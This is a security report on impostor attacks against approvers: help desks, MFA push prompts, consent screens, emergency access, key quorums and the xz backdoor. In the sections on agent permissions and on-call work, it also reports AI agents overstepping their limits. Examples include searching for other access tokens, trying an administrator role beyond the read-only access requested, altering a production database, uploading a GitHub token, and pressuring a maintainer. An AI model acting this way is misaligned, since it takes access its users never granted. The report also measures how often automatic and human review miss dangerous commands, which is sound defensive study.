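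In September 2026, Dutch media reported the arrest of a 23-year-old man suspected of involvement with ShinyHunters. He was convicted in 2023 of hacking and extorting companies, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlander (23) opgepakt in onderzoek naar hackersgroep ShinyHunters* (2026). That conviction concerned other attacks, and the arrest does not establish that he took part in this one.

### Why checks stay weak

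Some help desks skip a two-minute check even though one bad reset can cost tens of millions. This is partly because the people who would have to do the check are often not the people who would pay for the breach.

If a help desk handles 10,000 resets a year, an identity check that adds two minutes to each call takes about 333 hours, or $10,000 at $30 an hour. If skipping the check adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a clean-up as expensive as the $49 million that Clorox claims, the expected loss is $49,000 a year, so the check is worth the money to whoever would pay for the clean-up. But if a contractor runs the desk and its liability is capped at $5 million, its expected loss is only $5,000, half of what the check costs. All these figures except the $49 million are invented, and a contractor also has a reputation to protect, but the example shows how a sensible precaution can look like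 a waste of money to the company that could take it.

Contractors try to limit what they would owe for negligence. In its quarterly report to investors, *Form 10Q Q1 2026* (2026), Cognizant says that it attempts to do this by contract, but that courts may not always enforce those limits. The report describes several lawsuits in detail but does not name Clorox's. Cognizant says it does not expect the matters it leaves out to have a material effect on its financial position, although they could affect its results in a particular period. This expectation concerns the company's finances and is little guide to the merits of Clorox's case.

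Outsourced help desk workers are also less likely to know the people asking for help. An in-house technician at a small firm may recognise a colleague's voice or know whom to ask, while a contracted worker may serve thousands of employees they have never met. The FBI and CISA say Scattered Spider targets large companies and their contracted help desks in particular. But a large in-house desk has much the same problem, and a specialist contractor could in principle be better at checking identity because it can spread the cost of good tools over many clients. Darren James of Specops Software, which sells password-reset tools and so has an interest in the matter, told CPO Magazine that contractors should take ownership of verification and make it mandatory.

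Call-time targets can also discourage staff from verifying callers. If a desk measures how long each call takes and how many problems its staff solve on the first call, a worker who stops to verify a caller does worse on the first measure, and one who refuses a reset may do worse on both. A successful impostor's call appears in the statistics as a short call with a satisfied customer. A desk that scores only speed therefore gives its staff a reason to treat verification as optional, though the link between such targets and any of these breaches is an inference.

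Strict checks also lock out legitimate users. If a stricter procedure wrongly turns away 1% of callers, a desk with 10,000 genuine requests a year locks out 100 people. Some lose half a day's work, and the consequences may be more serious when a nurse can't open patient records or an engineer can't reach a failing system. These people and their managers complain at once, but the help desk doesn't see the breaches that the checks prevented.

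Organisations also can't reasonably expect desk workers to make up for a weak procedure with good judgement. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an impostor, and that an unusually perceptive worker suspects 90% of impostors and only 5% of genuine callers. Over 10,000 requests, the worker will suspect about 500 genuine callers and, on average, 0.9 impostors, so only about one suspected caller in 550 is an impostor. A worker who acted on every suspicion would spend years turning away genuine callers before stopping a single attack, and would probably stop being suspicious as a result.

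## On-call staff, approval prompts and emergency access

Some access decisions involve no conversation. A prompt appears on a screen, and whoever receives it chooses yes or no. The system treats a yes as proof that the person wanted the login, the application or the action, but it can't distinguish someone who read the prompt and agreed from someone who pressed the button to make it go away. The security of the approval therefore depends on the person's attention, which, unlike a password, gets weaker when the person is tired or has already seen too many prompts.

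### Login approvals

If a company's MFA relies on phone notifications, anyone who has a user's password can trigger one. In push bombing, also called MFA fatigue, an attacker sends them repeatedly until the user accepts. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) explains that users may accept by accident, out of annoyance, or because they mistake a prompt for a genuine request.

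An intruder got into the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022 by repeatedly triggering login approval requests to a contractor. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed the contractor's company password, which the intruder probably bought from other criminals. Each time the intruder tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request. This blocked access until the contractor accepted one.

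The contractor could approve only their own logins, but from that account the intruder reached several others and gained higher permissions in tools such as Slack, the company's chat service. The intruder apparently downloaded some internal messages and got into a tool for managing invoices, but Uber found no sign that they had reached the systems behind its public apps. Uber attributed the attack to someone affiliated with Lapsus$, a group that had breached several large technology companies that year.

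The contractor could approve the prompt without knowing anything shown on the login screen. The refused requests were also a warning that someone else had the password, because the phone prompt appears only after the correct password is entered. CISA advises security teams to investigate refusals for this reason. In its account, Uber does not mention any such investigation before the contractor approved a request.

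*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accepted a simple approval request on the first try. By the earlier calculation for 100 requests, an attacker with 100 employees' passwords would more likely than not get in by sending each employee one prompt. Weinert gives no figure for later prompts, so these studies don't show how much repeated prompts raise the chance that a user accepts.

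The usual remedy is number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the user must type into the phone app to approve the login. A user who receives an unexpected prompt can approve it only by getting the number from someone who has seen the login screen or by guessing. A guess at a two-digit number would be right about one time in 100.

Number matching does not prove that the person at the login screen owns the account. As Weinert acknowledges, an intruder can still try to send the user the number through another channel, and the account's safety then depends on the user refusing to enter it. A fake login page can also display a genuine number. CISA recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant authentication.

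Weinert reports that number matching "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks" in live customer environments when users were also shown the login's location and the application involved. The post gives no sample size or duration and doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and Microsoft was promoting its own product. A large effect is still plausible, because an accidental tap no longer lets anyone in. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for its Authenticator notifications from May 8, 2023 (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching*).

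The FBI and CISA still listed push bombing among Scattered Spider's methods in their July 2025 update. However, they marked the passages they had added in that update, and the one on push bombing was not marked, so the listing is weak evidence that the method was still working in 2025.

### Consent screens

A user who approves a consent screen can grant much more than a single login. The screen appears when an outside application requests access to the user's data, and it lists what the application could do, such as read email or copy files. If the user agrees, the login service issues tokens that let the application work in the background without the user. A security key doesn't prevent this, because the user has logged in at the genuine site. Changing the password may not end the access either, because the application uses the tokens instead.

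Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) describes attackers who email people a link to such a screen. UNC6040, the group that telephoned employees and got them to authorise a false application, wanted data that companies kept in Salesforce, a widely used service for customer records. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat*, an article reproduced from the security-training company KnowBe4, reports that dozens of organisations were compromised. The victims later received demands for payment to keep the stolen data private.

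Nobody outside the phone call had to approve the application. A company can add this check by letting staff request applications but having an administrator decide whether to approve them.

Administrators can make mistakes too, and the spread of AI agents gives impostors something new to imitate. *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, November 10, 2026) reported that criminals were posing as AI agents to get into corporate systems. The scam involves agent blueprints in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities in a company's login system. One press report is little evidence of how common the scam is, but a mistaken approval could do serious harm because of how blueprints are designed.

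A blueprint is a template from which a service creates agents' identities. Microsoft's *Agent blueprint* explains that it holds credentials, a special permission to create those identities, and a list of the access the agents need, which administrators see when they review a consent request. The credentials belong to the blueprint while the permissions belong to the individual agents, as Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out, so anyone who obtains the blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent made from it. The list shows an administrator what an agent could do, but it is much less useful for judging whether the agent's owner is honest. An administrator who regularly approves new agents may also see nothing unusual in another request.

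Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish using Microsoft Copilot Studio as a wrapper* (2025) described a related risk: an attacker can present a deceptive consent request through an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The familiar setting makes the request look safer than it is. Datadog recommends strict policies on which applications users may approve. Microsoft updated its consent policy in July 2025 and planned another update for October. For agents from outside suppliers, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) advises security teams to review the agents' existing permissions and restrict roles that would let someone take over a blueprint.

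### Permission requests from AI agents

Users have more reason to trust an AI agent's request for permission because it comes from a tool they chose to run. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally prompted the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave a figure of 97%.

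Most requests are harmless and users should accept them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But it can lead to habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps turning out not to matter. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A user would have to read for nearly three hours to find the dangerous one. Most people will start skimming long before that, and skimming will seem safe because almost every prompt they skim is harmless.

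In an Anthropic test, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. That drop fits habituation, though testers who worked through more prompts may also have worked differently from the others.

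The testers had little at stake, since they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can safely interrupt people less. People did better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

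| People who received the prompts | Unwanted actions refused when prompted |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Yan's participants, prompted for every action | 60% |
| Yan's participants, prompted after automatic review | 54% |
| Yan's participants, prompted under their own rules | 33% |

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped. One group saw all 18 prompts. For another group, automatic review cut the number to ten, seven of them for unwanted actions, but this group refused no more of those seven than the first group did. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

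People who wrote their own rules could set each category of action, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. That rate is partly a selection effect, because people who chose "never" received no prompts for those actions. Even counting automatic refusals, the group stopped only 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people prompted every time. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

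Professional programmers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are.

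Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if it leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions weren't individually reviewed, as happens when users turn off prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it does.

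Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on manipulative website designs and found that in 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But watching the agent also narrowed their attention. Eight participants described switching between its written plan and its live actions, often missing some of the actions.

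### Reducing the number of prompts

Anthropic's main response was auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether to allow each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a research preview. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and a later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

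In Anthropic's design, reading files and editing inside the project normally need no review. A fast check examines most other actions and passes the suspicious ones to a slower check, which reasons about them before deciding. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A human who reads those explanations doesn't have this protection. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

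Several actions that auto mode is meant to block involve credentials. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the computer for other access tokens without asking. In another, which Anthropic says auto mode stopped, a user requested read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers stopped only six of those 116 (5%), so adding their decisions would have raised the total caught to just under 90%. They did better on the commands that auto mode blocked, stopping 15% and approving the other 800, which means the two kinds of review tended to miss the same commands. A tired human behind an automatic reviewer may therefore add little protection.

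The automatic reviewer also makes mistakes that a careful person might avoid. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In those cases it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example by reading a vague instruction as permission for a destructive action. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

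Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own approval mode and may have done different work in each. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode soon after its launch. According to Yan, tests of this kind that used deliberately ambiguous requests found that automatic reviewers missed some actions beyond the user's authority.

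In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour and that automatic review is better, but objects that 11% of dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. In an earlier post, Willison argued for a sandbox, an isolated environment whose fixed rules limit the files and network connections an agent can reach. A sandbox can be combined with automatic review and has the advantage that its rules don't depend on human or machine judgement. Anthropic replies that sandboxes take work to maintain and that many tasks need access to something outside them.

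Automatic review also makes it harder for users to know why an action went ahead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little insight or control. None of the 21 proposed systems it surveyed combined low user effort with formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

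Designers could also choose better moments to ask. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at points during a task took 13.5% less time than confirming it all at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment did not test resistance to deception, but it suggests that people will tolerate some interruptions when there is something to decide.

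### The engineer on call

An on-call engineer faces all three kinds of prompt, sometimes within the same hour. An alert wakes the engineer, who has to log in, connect a diagnostic tool and perhaps let an AI agent run commands on a failing system. The engineer may have no colleague awake to consult. Refusing a legitimate request prolongs an outage already visible to customers, while the harm from approving a false one may not appear for days.

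There is little evidence about on-call staff specifically. The experiments above used paid testers and members of the public, and none observed an engineer at night during a real outage. The weak link between workload and clicking among hospital staff and the decline over Anthropic's test sessions are both consistent with worse judgement during on-call work, but neither shows how much worse an engineer's judgement becomes at night. However, experienced engineers may know their systems well enough to notice a request that makes no sense.

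The most relevant evidence about attackers comes from an FBI and CISA advisory on Scattered Spider. The group's members join victims' incident calls, and they sometimes create new user identities in the victim's systems and support them with false social media profiles. An engineer on such a call may hear from an unfamiliar colleague who has a working company account and a plausible public profile, but neither proves the colleague is real. The advisory does not indicate how often engineers granted access as a result.

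An AI agent that runs in an engineer's terminal often acts with the engineer's permissions, so an engineer who raises those permissions for an emergency also raises the agent's. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an attempt to change a production database and the upload of an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. During an outage, that review may fall to one tired person, so it is safer to give the agent a separate identity with narrower permissions that stay the same in an emergency.

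### Designing emergency access

Engineers who raise their own permissions during an incident leave a record under their own names. But a company also needs at least one powerful account that works when the normal login service is down. The credentials for that account must be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the login service, or nobody will be able to reach them during an outage.

Emergency access would be safer if it required two people, but a small team may have only one person awake. If one person can activate it alone, the design has to limit the damage a mistake can cause and make sure others find out quickly.

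A company can seal its emergency credentials by keeping each password or security key in a safe, or in a digital vault that records every opening, and replacing it after each use. An engineer can still get the credential within minutes. But nobody knows the password by heart, so an engineer would have to break the seal before reading it out to a caller, which leaves a trace and gives the engineer a moment to think.

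Short expiry removes access that people forget to revoke. If the system withdraws emergency permissions after an hour unless the engineer asks again, an intruder who obtains them can't use them the next day. Expiry does much less against quick theft, as at Odido, where blocking the account within an hour came too late. Emergency roles therefore also need a narrow scope, so that access granted to repair a payment system, for instance, doesn't include the customer database.

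An automatic notice should go to several people who aren't working on the incident and identify who opened the access, for which system and for what stated reason. The named engineer should also get a copy, because they will recognise the problem at once if they didn't open the access. The notice has to go through a system that the emergency account can't change, or an intruder could switch it off. Somebody also has to be awake to read it, which a large company can arrange by alerting staff in another time zone.

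A colleague reviews each use of emergency access, preferably the next working day, by comparing the log with what the repair required. The reviewer looks especially for new accounts, keys and application permissions, because these can outlast the emergency access. Reviewers can become habituated too, and a team that opens emergency access 20 times a week will probably start approving the reports unread. Giving on-call engineers narrow everyday permissions for common repairs keeps emergency access rare enough for people to notice when someone uses it.

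## Key custodians and shared control

Emergency access is risky partly because one tired person may have to use it alone. Organisations accept the delay of involving several people for a few powers, because a single mistake could affect millions of computers or move money that nobody can get back. Key custodians hold these powers, though some, such as volunteer software maintainers, wouldn't use that title.

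### What custodians protect

Many custodians look after a signing key, a secret number used to produce digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but only the secret key can produce one. Software companies sign their updates this way. A maintainer with release rights has power similar to a key custodian's, even if the project doesn't sign its releases.

Cryptocurrency reserves also depend on signing keys, since a payment needs only valid signatures from the wallet that holds the coins. Exchanges keep some coins in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet for quick withdrawals, and others in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. AI developers protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

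Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Once somebody notices, a company can revoke a stolen key and a project can withdraw a bad release. Nobody can reverse a confirmed payment on most blockchains, although some issuers can freeze their coins. Stolen weights are even harder to deal with, because the thief can make any number of copies and the developer can't revoke them.

### Hardware modules and split keys

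Custodians often keep an important key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that creates the key, stores it and signs with it internally. The attached computer sends data and gets back a signature, but never receives the key. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that an HSM is even safer without a network connection, but that people then have to meet to use it.

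A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key very hard to copy, but it signs whatever an authorised user submits, so an intruder who controls that user's computer may not need the key. The owner also has to trust the device. In October 2026, White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* described losses by users of more than 300 consumer devices that keep keys offline in a similar way. Ledger, the manufacturer, said at least one of them contained an unauthorised implant and that a reseller appeared to have sold the affected devices.

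Dual control limits misuse by requiring two people to act separately. A quorum extends the idea to larger groups by requiring at least k of n custodians, in any combination, to act together.

One way to enforce a quorum is to split the key. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer encodes the key in a random curve and gives each custodian one point on it. For a quorum of two, the curve is a straight line, and the key is the height where the line crosses the vertical axis. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key. A single point is consistent with every possible height, so one custodian learns nothing about the key. A quorum of k uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. The drawback is that custodians have to combine their points to recover the key, and the machine they use briefly holds all of it.

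A multisignature, or multisig, wallet avoids this by giving each custodian their own complete key. The wallet pays out only after it receives k valid signatures. No machine ever holds enough keys to act alone, but the protection depends on each custodian knowing what they are signing.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers detect forged answers. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, and the root key signing key is at the top. Anyone who misused it could, in principle, forge answers for any domain.

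The root key is routinely used only to sign a second key, which signs the root's records. Verisign, an American company, operates the second key. Each quarter it sends a signing request to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a function of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. According to CircleID (2023), the request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own set of keys to sign. The signatures expire, so even a mistaken one stops working fairly soon.

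IANA stores the request until the next ceremony. The HSMs that hold the root key stay in locked safes inside locked rooms. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate an HSM. These officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with Verisign, ICANN or ICANN's subsidiary PTI. Other people control the safes and operate the equipment so, as BTW Media points out, nobody can carry out the whole procedure alone.

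During the ceremony, a Verisign representative reads out a fingerprint of the request, a short value calculated from its contents, and the participants compare it with the value on the screen. Because the representative has brought the fingerprint separately, the comparison can reveal a wrong value on the screen.

The organisers also let outsiders watch. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records a ceremony in El Segundo, California, on August 12, 2026, with an archived live broadcast and separate audit footage. The ceremony was meant to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two HSMs.

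Much of the protection comes from scheduling use of the key well in advance. Everyone knows the date, so an urgent request to use the key tonight would look wrong whoever made it. An exchange that pays withdrawals around the clock can't limit key use to scheduled dates.

### How much a quorum helps

Suppose each custodian independently has probability p of approving a false request. Under a k-of-n quorum, the chance that enough of them approve is

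Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n custodians, and each term is the probability that exactly i of them approve.

If five custodians each have an independent 5% chance of approving a false request, and a quorum of three is required, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five approvals are 0.113%, 0.003% and 0.00003%. The total is about 0.116%, so the quorum is about 43 times less likely to approve a false request than a lone custodian.

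A 2% chance that one false display deceives every custodian at once, for example because they all read requests on the same compromised website, would raise the risk to 2% + 98% × 0.12%, or about 2.1%. That is about 18 times the earlier figure. The table compares several quorums under the same assumptions. Its last column gives the chance that the owners can no longer use the key if each custodian has a 5% chance of losing their share before anyone can replace it.

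| Quorum | False request approved, independent mistakes only | With a 2% chance of a shared false display | Key becomes unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 2.4% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.0% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 23% |

Moving from 3 of 5 to 5 of 7 makes independent mistakes almost 200 times rarer but hardly changes the total risk. Keeping 3 of 5 but halving the chance of a shared false display would reduce the total to about 1.1%. Once a modest quorum exists, an organisation gains more by giving custodians separate devices, software and sources of information than by recruiting more of them. Extra custodians can even increase the risk if the quorum stays the same. For example, 3 of 7 is riskier than 3 of 5 because an attacker has more people to try.

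The risk of losing a share limits how strict a quorum can be. Requiring all five custodians gives the best protection against independent mistakes, but a single lost share then makes the key unusable. If the key controls a cryptocurrency wallet, the coins are permanently lost. The root key has a separate recovery arrangement. BTW Media reports that restoring certain master material takes five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders. This is a higher quorum than for everyday signing, probably because people who can restore a key can also copy it.

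A very large quorum can fail too. White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, described the November 2026 theft from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service. Each of its 150 validators, the computers that run the service, was supposed to hold only part of the signing key, and signing needed 100 of them. The thief's transaction still carried a valid signature. If each validator had even a 5% chance of failing independently, the chance of 100 failing together would be practically zero, so the cause was almost certainly something they had in common. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed, but it had not published its findings.

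### Three signers and one false page

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cold wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several employees had to sign each transfer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they signed through Safe{Wallet}, a multisig service run by an outside supplier.

The attackers first used social engineering to deceive a developer at Bybit's supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and then stole session tokens for the supplier's cloud systems. This let them alter the page where Bybit's employees reviewed transactions. The employees saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but according to NCC Group, they were approving a request that handed over control of the wallet.

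The developer could change what the signers saw but had no authority over Bybit's money. The signers who did have that authority could see the transaction only through the supplier's page. Investigators found the altered code on all three signers' computers, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Three signers who read the same false page provide little more protection than one, and a fourth would probably have approved the request as well.

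Check Point Research concluded that multisig wallets no longer guarantee security if attackers can compromise the signers. Quorums are still worth keeping, because without one a thief needs to deceive only one person. They are safer if at least one signer decodes each transaction on a separate device, with software from a different supplier. Automated monitoring may also miss the theft. A researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM warned that when an attacker gains privileged access through deception, the resulting transactions may look normal to systems that search for unusual patterns.

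### Two thefts in 2026

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026. A five-member Security Council controlled its administrative functions, and any two members could approve a change. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the attackers got two members to sign transactions without realising that these would transfer control of the platform.

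Drift said the attack took six months to prepare. People who claimed to represent a trading firm first approached its contributors at a conference in autumn 2025 and kept meeting them in person. Drift attributed the operation to a North Korean state-affiliated group. According to The Record, the company said the people at those meetings were not North Korean and had verifiable professional backgrounds. Meeting in person, though a sensible response to a suspicious message, showed Drift's contributors that the visitors existed and knew their subject, but not whom they worked for.

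Rekt's *Drift Protocol* reports that days earlier, in a planned change, Drift had replaced four of the five signers and lowered the quorum from three to two. With the 5% failure rate used above, the lower quorum raises the risk from 0.12% to 2.3%. The real risk was probably higher, because impostors who spend months on a company's staff make each signer more likely to fail, and the same impostors may have influenced both signers.

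Drift also carried out administrative changes immediately, without a delay that would have given the other members time to object. Crowell & Moring recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. The two members had signed a kind of transaction that stays valid indefinitely, whereas a standard transaction on Drift's blockchain expires after roughly 90 seconds.

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. The stolen money was not protected by a human quorum. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The thieves had got Binance's own systems to sign the withdrawals. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that exchanges let hot wallets pay without human approval because customers want their money quickly.

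Binance published a fuller report on November 3. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had compromised two engineers' computers, one through a tampered developer tool and the other through a fake recruiter. Binance noticed the first infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were.

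The attackers later used an internal AI tool to help take over the systems of two wallet developers. Constantin's summary doesn't explain what the tool did, so it is hard to tell how much the AI helped. But a company that gives an AI tool access to its developers' systems has to protect that tool as carefully as an administrator's account.

Neither engineer had to approve a withdrawal. There appears to have been no separate approval for exceptionally large payments. Custodians couldn't review every payment, since one of the wallets involved had sent 18.9 million transactions, but they could review those above a limit. Binance counted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets as frozen or intercepted by November 3 and promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denied this.

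### The second maintainer of xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer with limited time for the project, was its only maintainer when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute in late 2021. The following year, accounts in the names of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about delays and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Duo reports that researchers consider this pressure a critical part of the deception, and Securelist treats all three names as fictitious identities.

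Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) reported, could then add code without anyone's approval. Tan was publishing releases by March 2023, and a February 2024 release contained a backdoor, hidden code that gives its author secret access. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the public disclosure to March 29, 2024, and describes this as apparently the first serious known attack on the supply chain of widely used open-source software.

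Collin had the authority to share release rights but was deceived about the person who received them. Sharing the work seemed safer than relying on one exhausted maintainer, but letting either of two maintainers publish alone (a 1-of-2 quorum) adds risk. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%. If both had to approve each release, both would have to fail, and the chance of that is 0.25%, provided that both are honest.

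One of the two xz Utils maintainers, Jia Tan, was the attacker, so a 2-of-2 rule requiring both to approve each release would have left Lasse Collin's review as the only protection. Collin might have missed the malicious code, because Tan had hidden it in test files. The rule would also have stopped releases whenever either maintainer was ill or busy, and unpaid projects often can't find a third person. Still, it would have given Collin a chance to check the code before it reached users.

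Withdrawing the backdoored XZ releases didn't remove every copy. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that researchers still found the backdoor in a dozen published Debian system images in August 2025. It also notes that two open-source foundations warned of similar takeover attempts on JavaScript projects soon after the attack. An AI agent has since pressured another open-source maintainer, so people no longer have to apply the pressure themselves.

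### Custody of AI model weights

An AI developer can't simply lock its weights in an HSM, because the model has to run on many powerful computers at once. Custody of weights therefore means limiting who can copy them out of those computers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes also kept weights on researchers' laptops. The speaker expected developers to increasingly confine storage to data centres.

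The main public yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. The FAR.AI talk summarises Level 1 as protection against amateurs, Level 3 as protection against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and Level 5 as protection for a developer that a state has made a priority target. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct methods of attack.

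RAND's newsletter highlighted steps that developers could take immediately, including giving fewer people access to model weights and hiring outsiders for red-teaming, in which authorised testers imitate attackers. Another RAND list of controls recommends encrypting weights and restricting access by role. These measures are useful, but an authorised person can still act alone unless a quorum rule requires a set number of people to agree. If any of ten authorised employees can copy the weights alone, and each has a 5% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least one is deceived is about 40%. Cutting the group to three lowers that to 14%, and if two of the three must approve, the chance that enough of them are deceived is 0.7%.

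Some developers describe multi-person control. OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to research storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person. Anthropic said the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-party authorisation for access to weights. These are the companies' own descriptions, and both may have changed their systems since. It is also unclear from them whether the approvers see each request through separate systems, which after the Bybit theft seems at least as important as the number of approvers.

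Protection against the most capable states is still mostly at the planning stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce because developers have to plan them years in advance.

A developer can list and guard the places where model weights are stored. In a follow-up to the 2024 report, RAND points out that the techniques behind a model are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Requiring a quorum for access can't control what researchers remember of these techniques.

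### Bribed, coerced and planted insiders

The calculations above treat custodians as honest people who make mistakes. Someone who has accepted a bribe or is being blackmailed knows what they are approving, so a more reliable display doesn't help. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists extortion, bribes and insider threats as a single category of attack in the RAND report. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data, the kind of information that makes later impersonation easier.

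Shared control makes bribery harder because the briber has to approach more people, any of whom may report the offer. If the briber approaches five custodians and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, at least one will do so about 97% of the time. The 50% is invented, and a custodian whose family has been threatened may be far less likely to report. An organisation that wants such reports needs a way for frightened employees to make them without losing their jobs.

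Custodians who work for the same manager aren't independent, because the manager can press all of them to approve. Requiring the root key's Crypto Officers to come from separate organisations protects against this pressure as well as against shared mistakes.

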